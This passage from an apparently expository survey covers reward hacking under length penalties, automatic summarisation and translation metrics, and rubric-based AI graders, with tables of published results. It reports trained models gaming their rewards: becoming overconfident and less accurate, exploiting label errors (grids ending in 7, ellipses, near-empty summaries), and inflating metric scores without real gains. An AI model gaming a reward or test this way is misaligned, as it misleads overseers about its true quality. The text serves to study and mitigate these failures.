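Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, looked for less obvious damage from a length penalty. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, for 600 steps with the reward

reward model's score − λ · (tokens / 100),

where λ is now the weight of the length penalty. They used λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each, and the same Skywork reward model as Li and colleagues. A small KL penalty applied throughout.

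They then gave the models 1,000 open-ended factual questions from TriviaQA and asked for the probability that each answer was right. They also used 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The last row shows how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

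| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Separation of right from wrong | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended and left MMLU accuracy unchanged, so a developer who checked only those two measures would have considered the penalty a success. But the models also became less accurate on TriviaQA and more confident. Training without the penalty had neither effect. The results for λ = 8 varied a lot between seeds, with a 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy of 0.29 to 0.52, but that whole interval is below the one for λ = 0, which was 0.53 to 0.58. The intervals for λ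 = 4 and λ = 0 overlap, so the smaller drop at λ = 4 may be due to chance.

Removing one way of scoring well pushes the generator towards another, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. Reward models tend to give hedged answers lower scores. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models by putting an admission of uncertainty in front of some answers. All five scored wrong answers higher when they were stated directly than when they were hedged. When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. Because hedging takes extra words, a length penalty adds to the pressure on a generator to drop its hedges.

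This explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not test it directly. Confidence rose by 0.04 between λ = 0 and λ = 8, while accuracy fell by 0.15, so most of the wider gap came from lost accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues did not check whether the reward for sounding confident caused that loss. They also tested only one generator, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

The penalty was also severe. At λ = 8, an answer 100 tokens longer than another had to score 8 points higher on the reward model to earn the same total reward. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead that large corresponds to a predicted probability above 99.9% that people would choose the longer answer. Unpenalised training had added only 12 tokens, so the answers had little excess length to remove. The penalty in effect made brevity a target in itself, because every further cut earned more reward, however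 short the answer already was.

Some newer reward models are biased against long answers. Fein and colleagues compared scores for concise and wordy versions of correct answers to school mathematics problems. An older reward model was much better at scoring the correct answer above a wrong one when the correct answer was wordy. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, penalised correct answers for wordiness and could score a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one.

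### Why the original data cannot reveal the substitution

Developers usually test a length correction on a fixed collection of answers, checking that scores no longer rise with length and that the reward model can still pick the better answer. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test of this kind can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the problem to another feature or lowers quality. This holds even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer in the collection. The outcome also depends on how length relates to other features in the generator's own answers, which the collection may not reflect.

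Their proof uses a simple model in which each answer has a length, a level of confidence and a quality, all following bell curves with a variance of 1. The reward model adds the three together, and the correction removes length from the sum. In the fixed collection the three features are unrelated, so the correction appears to work perfectly.

If the KL penalty has a weight of 1, optimisation shifts each feature's average by the sum of its covariances with the rewarded features, including its own variance if it is rewarded. Suppose the reward adds length, quality and confidence, each with a variance of 1. One generator's longer answers tend to be better (a covariance of 0.5) and less confident (−0.5), while quality and confidence are unrelated. Optimisation then raises quality by 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 and confidence by −0.5 + 1 = 0.5. If length is removed from the reward, both rise by 1, so the correction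 reduces the gain in quality and doubles the gain in confidence.

Suppose another generator's longer answers tend to be worse (−0.5) but are as confident as its short ones. The correction then increases the gain in quality from 0.5 to 1 and does not change confidence. The reward model, the correction and the fixed collection are the same in both cases, so nobody could have predicted from measurements of the collection which result would follow.

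A collection of the generator's own answers is an exception, because a developer can estimate the outcome of optimisation by giving more weight to the answers it would favour. The estimate is poor if the generator rarely produced such answers before. Otherwise, the developer has to optimise the generator, or at least run best-of-n, and examine the new outputs. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and trying two different generators. A problem could still move to a feature that nobody tracks.

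They also re-tested a published correction by Huang and colleagues, which estimates how a reward model's scores vary with length and subtracts that trend. Across five reward models, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04 when they pooled answers to all prompts. But best-of-n only compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. Choosing the best of 64 answers with the corrected scores gave better results than the uncorrected scores for two reward models, worse results for two, and no clear change for the other. Fein and colleagues' own correction, which removes a length-related pattern from the reward model's internal activity, improved the results for four of the five. (The two papers share their lead authors.)

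One of the five was the reward model that Li and colleagues used when Qwen3-8B's answers doubled in length. Before any correction, its scores for answers to the same prompt had a correlation of only 0.13 with length. A weak correlation in a fixed set of answers can evidently still lead to a large increase in length under optimisation.

Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 published works on reducing such biases. Five showed a drop in true quality in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these came from the re-test just described. Twelve reported better outputs but did not measure enough other features to rule out a substitution. The remaining thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on output quality. None of the 30 measured confidence in the optimised generator's answers, even though a length penalty is likely to affect it. A method could fall short of Lamparth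 and colleagues' demanding standard of proof and still work, but nobody can tell from the published results how common substitution is.

### Additive and multiplicative penalties

The form of the penalty also matters. Li and colleagues compared several designs under an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Lamparth and colleagues also used. For each prompt, the generator writes a group of answers, and the program turns each reward into an advantage:

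advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative ones less likely.

A fixed cut-off takes reward away from answers over a certain length, such as 4,000 tokens. An additive penalty subtracts an amount that depends on length, whatever the quality of the answer, as in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment. Li and colleagues propose a multiplicative penalty instead, which they call Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR3):

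reward = quality score / (1 + α · length / group's average length).

The table compares the two penalties on an invented group of two answers, one of 1,000 tokens and one of 100, which average 550. The additive penalty subtracts 0.1 for every 100 tokens. The multiplicative penalty uses α = 0.33, the value Li and colleagues chose for mathematics, and divides the long answer's quality score by 1.6 and the short answer's by 1.06. Each cell lists the long answer first.

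| Case | Quality scores | Rewards with additive penalty | Rewards with multiplicative penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer much better | 0.9 and 0.2 | −0.10 and 0.10 | 0.56 and 0.19 |
| Both answers worthless | 0 and 0 | −1.00 and −0.10 | 0 and 0 |
| Long answer slightly better | 0.9 and 0.8 | −0.10 and 0.70 | 0.56 and 0.75 |

With the additive penalty, the bad short answer scores higher than the good long one, as happens whenever the penalty on the extra tokens exceeds the difference in quality. A smaller penalty only increases the difference in length needed for this to happen. The multiplicative penalty divides quality by a number that depends on length, so an answer with zero quality scores zero however short it is. The long answer's divisor is about 1.5 times the short answer's, so the short answer needs at least two thirds of the long one's quality, or about 0.6 here, to score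 higher.

GRPO makes the additive penalty's effect worse when both answers are worthless. The rewards then differ only because of length, and dividing by the standard deviation gives the short answer an advantage of +1 and the long one −1, however small the penalty is. On questions that are too hard for it, the generator therefore learns to give shorter answers that are still worthless. The multiplicative penalty leaves both rewards at 0, so the generator learns nothing from the difference in length. Li and colleagues tried additive penalties of several strengths, and each time the answers quickly became shorter and the quality score fell.

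A common remedy is to penalise length only in correct answers. If every answer is either right or wrong, this is equivalent to multiplying the correctness score by a length-based factor. If scores are graded, someone must decide how good an answer has to be before the penalty applies. In Li and colleagues' chat experiments, every threshold they tried produced lower quality scores than training with no penalty, and answers that were too short.

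### A smooth penalty that did harm

The next table shows how a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model did after 800 training steps with different penalties. AIME24 is a hard mathematics competition for American high-school students, and MATH500 is a set of 500 mostly easier problems. Scores are percentages, and the token counts include the model's reasoning.

| Training | AIME24 score | AIME24 tokens | MATH500 score | MATH500 tokens |
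|---|---|---|---|---|
| No length penalty | 41.0 | 12,885 | 87.2 | 5,788 |
| Cut-off at 4,000 tokens | 32.5 | 3,419 | 86.5 | 1,438 |
| Cut-off at 8,000 tokens | 34.8 | 6,684 | 87.6 | 2,918 |
| Relative-length penalty, weight 0.01 | 41.4 | 9,544 | 76.0 | 1,349 |
| Relative-length penalty, weight 0.2 | 41.3 | 10,412 | 60.5 | 1,265 |
| GR3 | 44.0 | 8,760 | 88.7 | 2,405 |

The cut-offs did little harm on MATH500, where most solutions fit within the limit, but cost 6 to 9 points on AIME24, where many do not. The relative-length penalty had the opposite pattern. It came from an earlier method known as Efficiently and applied only to correct answers, with a size of

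weight · s((length − group's average length) / group's standard deviation of length),

where s is a smooth S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. No answer could ever lose more than 0.2 points, and no single token made a sudden difference. By the usual signs this was a soft target, and yet the MATH500 score fell from 87.2 to 60.5.

Li and colleagues trace the damage to the division by the standard deviation. On an easy problem, a generator's answers are often nearly the same length. If the standard deviation is 5 tokens, an answer 10 tokens longer than average is 2 standard deviations above it, and s rises from 0.5 to 0.88. On a hard problem where the standard deviation is 500, the same 10 tokens raise s only to 0.505. The penalty was therefore harshest on easy problems, where there was least to cut. Asked to rotate the complex number 7 + 2i by 90 degrees anticlockwise, one trained model wrote a single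 garbled line of working and gave −2i instead of −2 + 7i.

The weight of 0.01 is twenty times smaller, but the MATH500 score still fell to 76.0. GRPO's normalisation may be partly responsible. If every answer in a group is correct, only the length penalty separates the rewards, and dividing by their standard deviation cancels the weight. GR3 would have the same problem, so Li and colleagues exclude groups in which every answer gets the top score. Their formula also divides length by the group's average length, which does not shrink towards zero as the answers become similar in length.

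GR3 can also be too strong. With α = 1, training cut MATH500 answers to 848 tokens, but the score was 83.0, slightly below the 83.9 from before training. At α = 0.33 the score was 89.3 with 2,214 tokens, and at 0.1 it was 88.2 with 3,419. To choose α, Li and colleagues run a short trial at the start of training and take the largest value at which a top-scoring answer of average length almost never falls below the group's average reward.

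For the chat models, α was only 0.00133, so an answer of twice the average length lost about 0.13% of its reward compared with an average one. Even so, Qwen3-8B's answers on Arena-Hard-Auto averaged 1,178 tokens, hardly more than before training, and it scored 92.8, compared with 90.6 for the version whose answers had doubled in length. A penalty this small probably works because the quality scores within a group are often nearly equal, so a slight difference can decide which answers get positive advantages. However, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on programming problems scored slightly lower with GR3 than without it, 41.6 compared with 42.4, while using about a third fewer tokens.

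### Letting quality set the direction

The example with quality scores of 0.9 and 0.8 shows a weakness in multiplicative penalties. Training should make the 0.9 answer more likely because it is better, but the penalty gives it the lower reward, so training makes it less likely. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by applying GR3 to stored groups of answers. GR3 reversed the direction of the update in 11.73% of cases when quality scores were graded, but in only 0.30% when the scores were converted to pass or fail. Essays, advice and conversation are normally given graded scores, and two good answers may differ by very little.

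Their alternative calculates advantages from quality alone, then adjusts them for length. An answer gets a bonus only if its advantage is already positive and it is shorter than the average of all answers with positive advantages, itself included. Long answers are not penalised, and the bonus never reverses an update because it only increases advantages that are already positive. Suppose three answers have quality scores of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.2 and lengths of 1,000, 400 and 100 tokens. The first two are above the average quality of 0.65, and their average length is 700 tokens, so the 400-token answer receives a bonus. The 100-token answer is the shortest but receives no bonus because its quality is below average. The bonus is larger when the good answers are close in quality and smaller when one is clearly better.

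Weng and colleagues trained two models and compared the methods at settings that made answers about 30% shorter than training on quality alone did. The scores in the table are averages over tests of instruction-following, difficult requests and creative writing.

| Training | Qwen3-4B score | Qwen3-4B tokens | GLM-4.7-Flash score | GLM-4.7-Flash tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.5 | 3,792 | 43.0 | 6,571 |
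| Quality only | 32.0 | 4,207 | 60.3 | 7,199 |
| GR3 | 29.2 | 2,824 | 55.1 | 4,780 |
| Quality first, then a length bonus | 32.3 | 2,845 | 60.0 | 4,904 |

GR3 kept 70% to 76% of the improvement from training, while the new method kept 98% to 102%. On Qwen3-4B, GR3 lost part of the improvement at every strength Weng and colleagues tried, so Li and colleagues' description of GR3 as "lossless" seems too strong for open-ended tasks. A version with a bonus of fixed strength also preserved the direction of every update but kept much less of the improvement, so preserving the direction was not enough by itself.

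The averages hide a drop in instruction following that length control did not cause. GLM-4.7-Flash scored 53.0 on the instruction-following test before training, 40.1 after training on quality alone, and 39.0 with the length bonus. The "quality" score that set the direction of the updates came from the same Skywork reward model that Li and Lamparth had used, so protecting that direction also protects the reward model's mistakes.

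### Refitting the reward during training

All of these penalties leave the original reward model in place. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, instead kept updating the reward, without using preference comparisons. They trained a simple classifier to tell 4,000 demonstration answers, written by GPT-5.1 for adults or children, from the generator's own answers. The classifier used eight features, including length and separate ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness. The generator received a higher reward the more its answer resembled a demonstration.

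When the classifier was fitted once and then frozen, the generator's answers grew from an average of 574 tokens to 1,480, although the demonstrations averaged only 532. The classifier had learned to associate length with demonstrations, and nothing in the reward kept answers from growing longer than the demonstrations. By the end, the classifier gave a demonstration a higher score than one of the generator's answers in only about 8% of pairs, even though the score was supposed to measure resemblance to the demonstrations.

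Refitting the classifier on recent answers during training kept the average length near 648 tokens. Once the generator's answers are longer than the demonstrations, a refitted classifier can learn to treat excessive length as a sign that the generator wrote the answer, and the reward for extra words shrinks or reverses. The demonstrations thus set a moderate target for length, so nobody has to tune a penalty. Wolf and colleagues repeatedly retrained a reward model on a similar principle, but they needed fresh preference comparisons in every round.

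The refitted version beat the original chat model in 85.8% of comparisons that had a clear winner, and the frozen version in 58.1%. Both versions started from a model trained only to imitate the demonstrations, which won 79.0%, so the frozen reward had made the answers considerably worse. A single AI model judged the comparisons, and Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that its bias toward certain styles or lengths may have affected the results.

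When length was removed from the classifier's features, the frozen version won 83.7% of comparisons and the refitted one 84.6%, almost as many as with length included. Most of the benefit of refitting therefore came from repairing the damage the length feature had caused. In this case, leaving length out of the reward worked nearly as well as controlling it.

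## Summaries and translations optimised against automatic metrics

Automatic metrics for summaries and translations are meant to measure overall quality, usually by comparing an output with a human-written reference. Because these metrics are so easy to run, developers use them to train systems and choose between candidate outputs, as well as to test the results.

### How the metrics compute a score

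ROUGE, the usual metric for summaries, counts what an output shares with the reference. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. The common version of ROUGE-1 is

F1 = 2 · matching words / (words in the output + words in the reference).

BLEU, long the standard metric for translation, measures the share of the output's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the reference. It takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the score if the output is shorter than the reference. A newer, related metric, chrF, compares short sequences of characters.

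Suppose the reference is "The council closed the bridge after engineers found cracks". The table scores two invented outputs.

| Output | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials shut the bridge because inspectors discovered damage | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0 |
| The council closed the bridge after engineers found no cracks | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.78 |

The first output is accurate but shares only the words "the" and "bridge" with the reference, and its BLEU score is 0 because no three-word sequence matches. The second output is false, but it contains all nine words of the reference and adds only one.

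Learned metrics can treat "shut" and "closed" as equivalent. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) describes how the best known, COMET, works. A multilingual neural network turns the source text, the translation and the reference into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and from these COMET predicts the rating a person would give. Its developers trained it on human ratings of past translations, minimising the squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. Other learned metrics include BLEURT, MetricX and xCOMET. Some, such as COMETKiwi, need only the source and the translation, not a reference.

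Like a reward model, a learned metric is least reliable on outputs unlike those the raters saw. Metrics can also favour one aspect of quality over another. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One* (2025) found that one version of COMETKiwi strongly favours accuracy over fluency. The standard test for ranking metrics has the same bias, so metrics that share it do well.

### Training summaries on ROUGE

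*A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) compared three ways of training a model to summarise news articles. The first trained it only to predict the words of human summaries, the second used reinforcement learning with ROUGE-L as the reward, and the third combined the two objectives. People then rated summaries of 100 articles on a scale from 1 to 10.

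| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting human summaries | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE reward only | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Of the three models Paulus and colleagues compared, the one with the highest ROUGE score wrote the least readable summaries, often with short or truncated sentences near the end. The model trained on both ROUGE and an objective that favoured ordinary human wording scored about 1.3 ROUGE points lower but received the best human ratings. Combining the objectives was a clear success, since the second limited what the model could do to raise ROUGE. The ROUGE objective had a weight of 0.9984 and the other 0.0016, but the two are on different scales, so the weights do not show how strongly each influenced the model.

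Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, compared ROUGE with a reward model trained on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. They generated several summaries of each post, kept the one that each measure scored highest, and asked people to judge the results. Selecting by ROUGE stopped improving quality sooner, and at a substantially lower level, than selecting by the reward model. ROUGE matched people's choices about 57% of the time for summaries from models trained on human examples, but about 50% of the time, which is chance, for summaries from the model trained on human feedback. The reward model could also be overoptimised. When reinforcement learning pushed its score too far, people judged the summaries to be worse.

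### Three ways a learned metric can mislead training

*Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) sorts such failures by their origin in the metric's training data.

Some flaws in learned metrics come from labelling errors. Pang and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise valid Sudoku grids, using a million examples. Of these, 500 were invalid grids labelled as valid, and all 500 ended in 7. The classifier was 99.3% accurate on a test set, but a generator trained on its scores soon ended about 85% of its grids in 7, and fewer than 15% of its grids were valid. When a generator was instead trained to imitate the examples labelled valid, including the mislabelled ones, 74.7% of its grids were valid.

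Correct labels can also contain misleading patterns. Expert annotators of Chinese–English translations marked 98.3% of ellipses as free of errors, presumably because an ellipsis is hard to get wrong. When Pang and colleagues used these labels to reward a translation model word by word, more than three quarters of its translations ended up containing an ellipsis. Its BLEU score never exceeded 21.0, compared with 23.1 before.

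The third origin is a gap in the training data. One classifier, used to label summaries as faithful or unfaithful to news articles, was trained only on summaries of at least seven tokens. Over 90% of the summaries from a model trained on the classifier's scores had at most two tokens, so they contained almost nothing that could be unfaithful.

### Choosing among candidate translations

A translation system can also use a metric without any retraining, by generating several candidates and keeping one. In reranking, a reference-free metric scores each candidate and the program keeps the highest, which is best-of-n. Minimum Bayes risk decoding, or MBR, instead uses the candidates as substitute references for one another. It chooses the candidate y with the highest average score:

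average score of y = (1/n) · Σ metric(y, yⱼ),

where y₁ to yₙ are the candidates. Suppose a metric scores candidates A and B at 0.8 when compared with each other, A and C at 0.7, and B and C at 0.4. Leaving out each candidate's comparison with itself, the averages are 0.75 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.55 for C, so the program chooses A. MBR favours a translation that resembles many of the others, as the metric measures resemblance.

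Optimising translations against an automatic metric can produce real improvements. In *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (2021), professional translators gave significantly higher ratings to translations chosen by minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding with BLEURT than to those from beam search, a standard method that looks for high-probability text. MBR with BLEU made little difference. It is hard to know how large an improvement is, because the metric's errors affect which outputs are selected, as do its correct judgments.

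Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, measured the effect with Tower-v2, a 7-billion-parameter translation model, which generated 20 candidates for each text. The table shows English–Chinese results. The baseline, greedy decoding, takes the most probable token at each step. Higher scores are better except for MetricX, which here estimates errors, so lower is better.

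| Method | chrF | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 43.23 | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 1.40 |
| MBR with chrF | 43.45 | 43.97 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 1.42 |
| MBR with COMET | 39.75 | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 1.30 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 38.91 | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 1.29 |

Each metric gave its highest score to the translations it had been used to choose. Choosing by COMET raised COMET by 1.16 points, a gain that would normally imply that people prefer the new system more than 90% of the time. But chrF and BLEU fell by about 4 points, and BLEURT fell slightly. The drop in chrF and BLEU does not prove that the translations were worse, because these metrics also penalise good translations with unusual wording. In the other three language directions, the learned metrics agreed.

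When Pombal and colleagues replaced the 7-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter one, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for more than 70% of sentences. When they instead kept the smaller model and used COMET to choose among its translations, the metrics still moved together for about 63% of sentences, but for roughly a third COMET rose while chrF fell. Human ratings from a separate set of English–Chinese translations showed the same distortion. The misleading gains therefore came from a minority of sentences, which an average over a whole test set would hide.

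Replacing the metric with a language model that grades translations did not solve the problem. In Chinese–English translation, minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding with Prometheus 2 as the grader raised the average Prometheus 2 score from 3.54 to 4.06, but COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99.

Metrics disagreed much less when one was used only to select training data. Pombal and colleagues used COMETKiwi to select 80,000 training examples from a pool of 10 million existing translations, then trained a small model on them in the ordinary way. Every metric improved compared with training on a random selection, including chrF (from 24.36 to 26.57) and BLEU (from 21.70 to 26.16). The selection was strict, but it was limited to existing translations, and the model never received a score for its own output.

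### What human raters found at WMT

Translation researchers can check such results against human judgements every year at WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, where many systems translate the same texts. Pombal and colleagues, who worked at Unbabel, the company that developed Tower-v2, report that a version of the system that chose its translations by MBR with COMET came first in WMT24's automatic ranking for all 11 language pairs, but not in the human ranking. The organisers had based the automatic ranking on MetricX and COMETKiwi rather than COMET, but these metrics were evidently similar enough to COMET to share its errors.

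In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025), the WMT25 organisers warned that their automatic ranking might favour systems that use reranking or MBR, and said that the official ranking would come from human evaluation. For WMT26, the organisers (2026) planned to have people evaluate every submitted system and to stop using automatic scores to eliminate the weaker ones, except perhaps for obvious outliers.

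To test the metrics themselves, WMT uses soft pairwise accuracy, which covers every pair of systems. For each pair, it compares how strongly the human ratings indicate that one system is better with how strongly the metric does:

accuracy for a pair = 1 − |p(human) − p(metric)|,

where each p is a p-value, a number from 0 to 1 from a statistical test of which system is better. A perfect metric scores 1 on average. A metric that was undecided about every pair would have p = 0.5 throughout and would score at least 0.5.

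*Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's translation team, reproduces the WMT26 results for eight language directions. At ranking systems, the best AI graders scored about 0.92, chrF 0.89, COMET 0.86 and xCOMET 0.82, while a reference-free COMETKiwi model scored 0.72. chrF, which only compares characters, was therefore more accurate than several metrics trained on human ratings. One possible reason is that developers now optimise so many systems against learned metrics that these metrics no longer separate good systems from well-optimised ones. The figures alone cannot confirm this, because modern systems are also better and harder to tell apart, and the learned metrics are several years old. COMET still did slightly better than chrF at scoring individual passages.

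In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) chose translations by having language models compare candidates two at a time and keeping the one with the most votes. In their tests on WMT25 data, this worked much better than scoring each candidate separately. However, the votes are still a proxy for quality, and a system that chooses translations this way may have an unfair advantage when similar AI models grade it.

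### Judging with a metric from another family

The simplest precaution is to optimise with one metric and evaluate with another. The held-out metric helps if its errors differ from those of the first, but it does not change the optimisation or its target.

Learned translation metrics often make errors too similar for one to check another reliably. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) compared metric scores with human ratings and found that learned metrics overestimated the quality of translations selected using either the same metric or another learned one. Pombal and colleagues tested several alternatives on the WMT24 data, using only pairs of systems that included the COMET-optimised Tower-v2. The second column of results covers Tower-v2's comparisons with three of the strongest rivals: GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

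| Evaluator | Accuracy, all rivals | Accuracy, strong rivals |
|---|---|---|
| COMET (used to choose the translations) | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| xCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| Corrected COMET | 0.828 | 0.685 |

No single alternative did better than COMET, even though COMET had helped produce the translations. The other learned metrics were too closely related to it. chrF was much less closely related but also much less accurate, and against strong rivals it did worse than a metric that scored every comparison as a tie. Its good result at WMT26 therefore does not make it a safe choice in general, because a held-out evaluator needs to be accurate as well as independent.

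The last row shows Pombal and colleagues' own remedy. They trained a program to predict a translation's COMET score from its scores on several other metrics, using translations chosen without COMET. They then replaced Tower-v2's real COMET scores with the predicted ones. If a translation's COMET score is much higher than its other scores would suggest, the correction removes most of the excess. In the main test the benefit was very small. Using only metrics that need a reference, and learning from all the other systems, raised the accuracy across all rivals to 0.866. That was the best result from many versions compared on the same data, so it may be somewhat too high.

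### Mixing metrics

A developer can also optimise for several metrics together. Suppose one candidate translation ranks first of 20 by COMET but fifteenth by BLEURT and seventeenth by chrF, while another ranks third, second and fourth. Selecting by COMET alone would pick the first, but selecting by average rank would pick the second (3 against 11). Winning then requires exploiting several metrics together. Kovacs and colleagues found that human raters preferred translations chosen by MBR with a mixture of metrics to those chosen with one.

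Combining metrics broadens the target, but the system still maximises the combined score without limit and can exploit any error the metrics share. Pombal and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between COMET and BLEURT scores for individual translations. Some of this correlation presumably reflects real quality, but adding BLEURT to COMET protects less against this exploitation than adding a metric with different errors.

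In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) supplemented an automatic metric with additions that address specific errors. They wanted to train translation models for languages with few existing translations, so they used a version of MetricX that needs no reference translation. It scores translations from −25 to 0 (best), but misses some obvious mistakes. When an English sentence was meant to be translated into Chinese, it gave −2.36 to a Korean translation and −2.05 to a Chinese one with an invented ending. A reference-free metric can even give a perfect score to an exact copy of the source, and training on it can produce a model that just repeats its input.

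Their reward has two extra parts:

reward = −25 if the translation is in the wrong language; otherwise MetricX score + 20 · word-alignment score.

A program calculates the word-alignment score by matching words in the source with words of similar meaning in the translation, then combining the matched share of each text into an F1 score. If a 10-word source and a 10-word translation have 9 matches, the score is 0.9. Adding five invented words to the end of the translation lowers the score to 0.72 and the reward by 3.6 points.

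After this training, an 8-billion-parameter model's average translation score from Gemini 3 Flash rose from 57.25 to 67.03 across more than 1,400 language directions. Its score on a version of BLEU, which was not part of the reward, rose from 17.27 to 19.49. Part of the improvement in the Gemini score may come from the model using the right language more often, since the evaluation gave the lowest possible score to any translation in the wrong language.

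The language rule is a hard target, which seems appropriate here because a translation into the wrong language is useless however well it reads. Once the language is right, the model can gain nothing more from the rule. It can keep raising the word-alignment score, however, and that score could penalise a good free translation, such as one of an idiom with no word-for-word equivalent, although the MetricX score can outweigh the penalty.

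### Blending a metric with the model's own probability

A target becomes softer if the system also has to keep its output probable under the original model. For reranking, the combined score could be

metric score + w · log(probability of the translation under the model).

Suppose candidate A has a metric score of 0.90 and a log-probability of −30, and candidate B has 0.88 and −20. Without the log-probability term, A wins. B wins once that term's weight, w, exceeds 0.002, because the model assigns B a much higher probability and its metric score is only slightly lower. The developer can adjust w, much like the weight of a KL penalty.

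Choosing from a small pool of candidates limits how far a system can move from the original model, as it does in best-of-n. Under any selection rule, the KL divergence from the model's distribution is at most log n, or 3.0 nats for the 20 candidates used by Pombal and colleagues. COMET's scores became misleading within that limit, so keeping outputs close to the original model does not make a metric trustworthy.

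Pang and colleagues found a similar result in training when they rewarded a German–English translation model with BLEURT scores and added a KL penalty. BLEURT rose from 63.9 to 65.5, but long translations became increasingly repetitive, even with a large penalty. BLEURT's training data contained very few repetitive translations, and the metric gave them about the same scores as other translations.

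The model's probability is also only a proxy for quality. Pang and colleagues point out that models often assign high probabilities to repetitive text and to translations that are much too short, so strongly favouring probable text can cause errors too. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* reports that, in the successful experiment with BLEURT, the translations professionals rated highest were less probable under the model than those from beam search. A large enough w would have rejected many of them.

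## Prose written to please an AI grader

Good essays on the same subject may share hardly a sentence, so comparing an essay with a reference text is a poor way to measure its quality. Developers often use a language model to judge open-ended writing instead, and usually give it a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. The judge's score is a proxy for what a human reader would prefer.

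### From a rubric to a reward

The judge receives the task, the answer and the rubric in its prompt, and decides whether the answer meets each criterion. A program then combines the verdicts:

reward = Σ wₖ · sₖ / Σ wₖ,

where sₖ is 1 if the judge marks criterion k as met and 0 otherwise, and wₖ is the weight of that criterion. Developers can train a generator on this reward as on any other, often with GRPO. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) proposed such training for subjects where no program can check the answer.

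*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that when a score is the sum of separate verdicts, an answer can fail a critical criterion and make up the lost points by meeting easier ones. For example, a rubric for a question about a medicine might give 5 points for the correct dose and 2 points each for side effects, interactions with other drugs, storage, missed doses and brand names. The table compares two invented answers. In the last column, dose, side effects and interactions form a single item worth 9 points, which an answer earns only if it gets all three right.

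| Answer | Criteria met | Reward, item by item | Reward, first three grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Dose, side effects, interactions | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B | Everything except the dose | 0.67 | 0.40 |

When each item is scored separately, the answer with the wrong dose scores highest. An ordinary checklist lets the other criteria outweigh the dose, which they should not be able to do. Grouping the criteria makes most of the reward depend on getting the dose right. The drawback is that an answer with the right dose loses all 9 points if it omits the interactions.

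Another option is to show the judge the whole rubric and ask for one overall score. Scale AI's *rubrics as rewards* reports that this version of its method worked best. The trained model scored 0.3194 on the medical benchmark HealthBench-1k, compared with 0.2489 for a model trained on simple overall ratings. An AI grader also scores this benchmark using rubrics, so the result does not show what patients or doctors would prefer.

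### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

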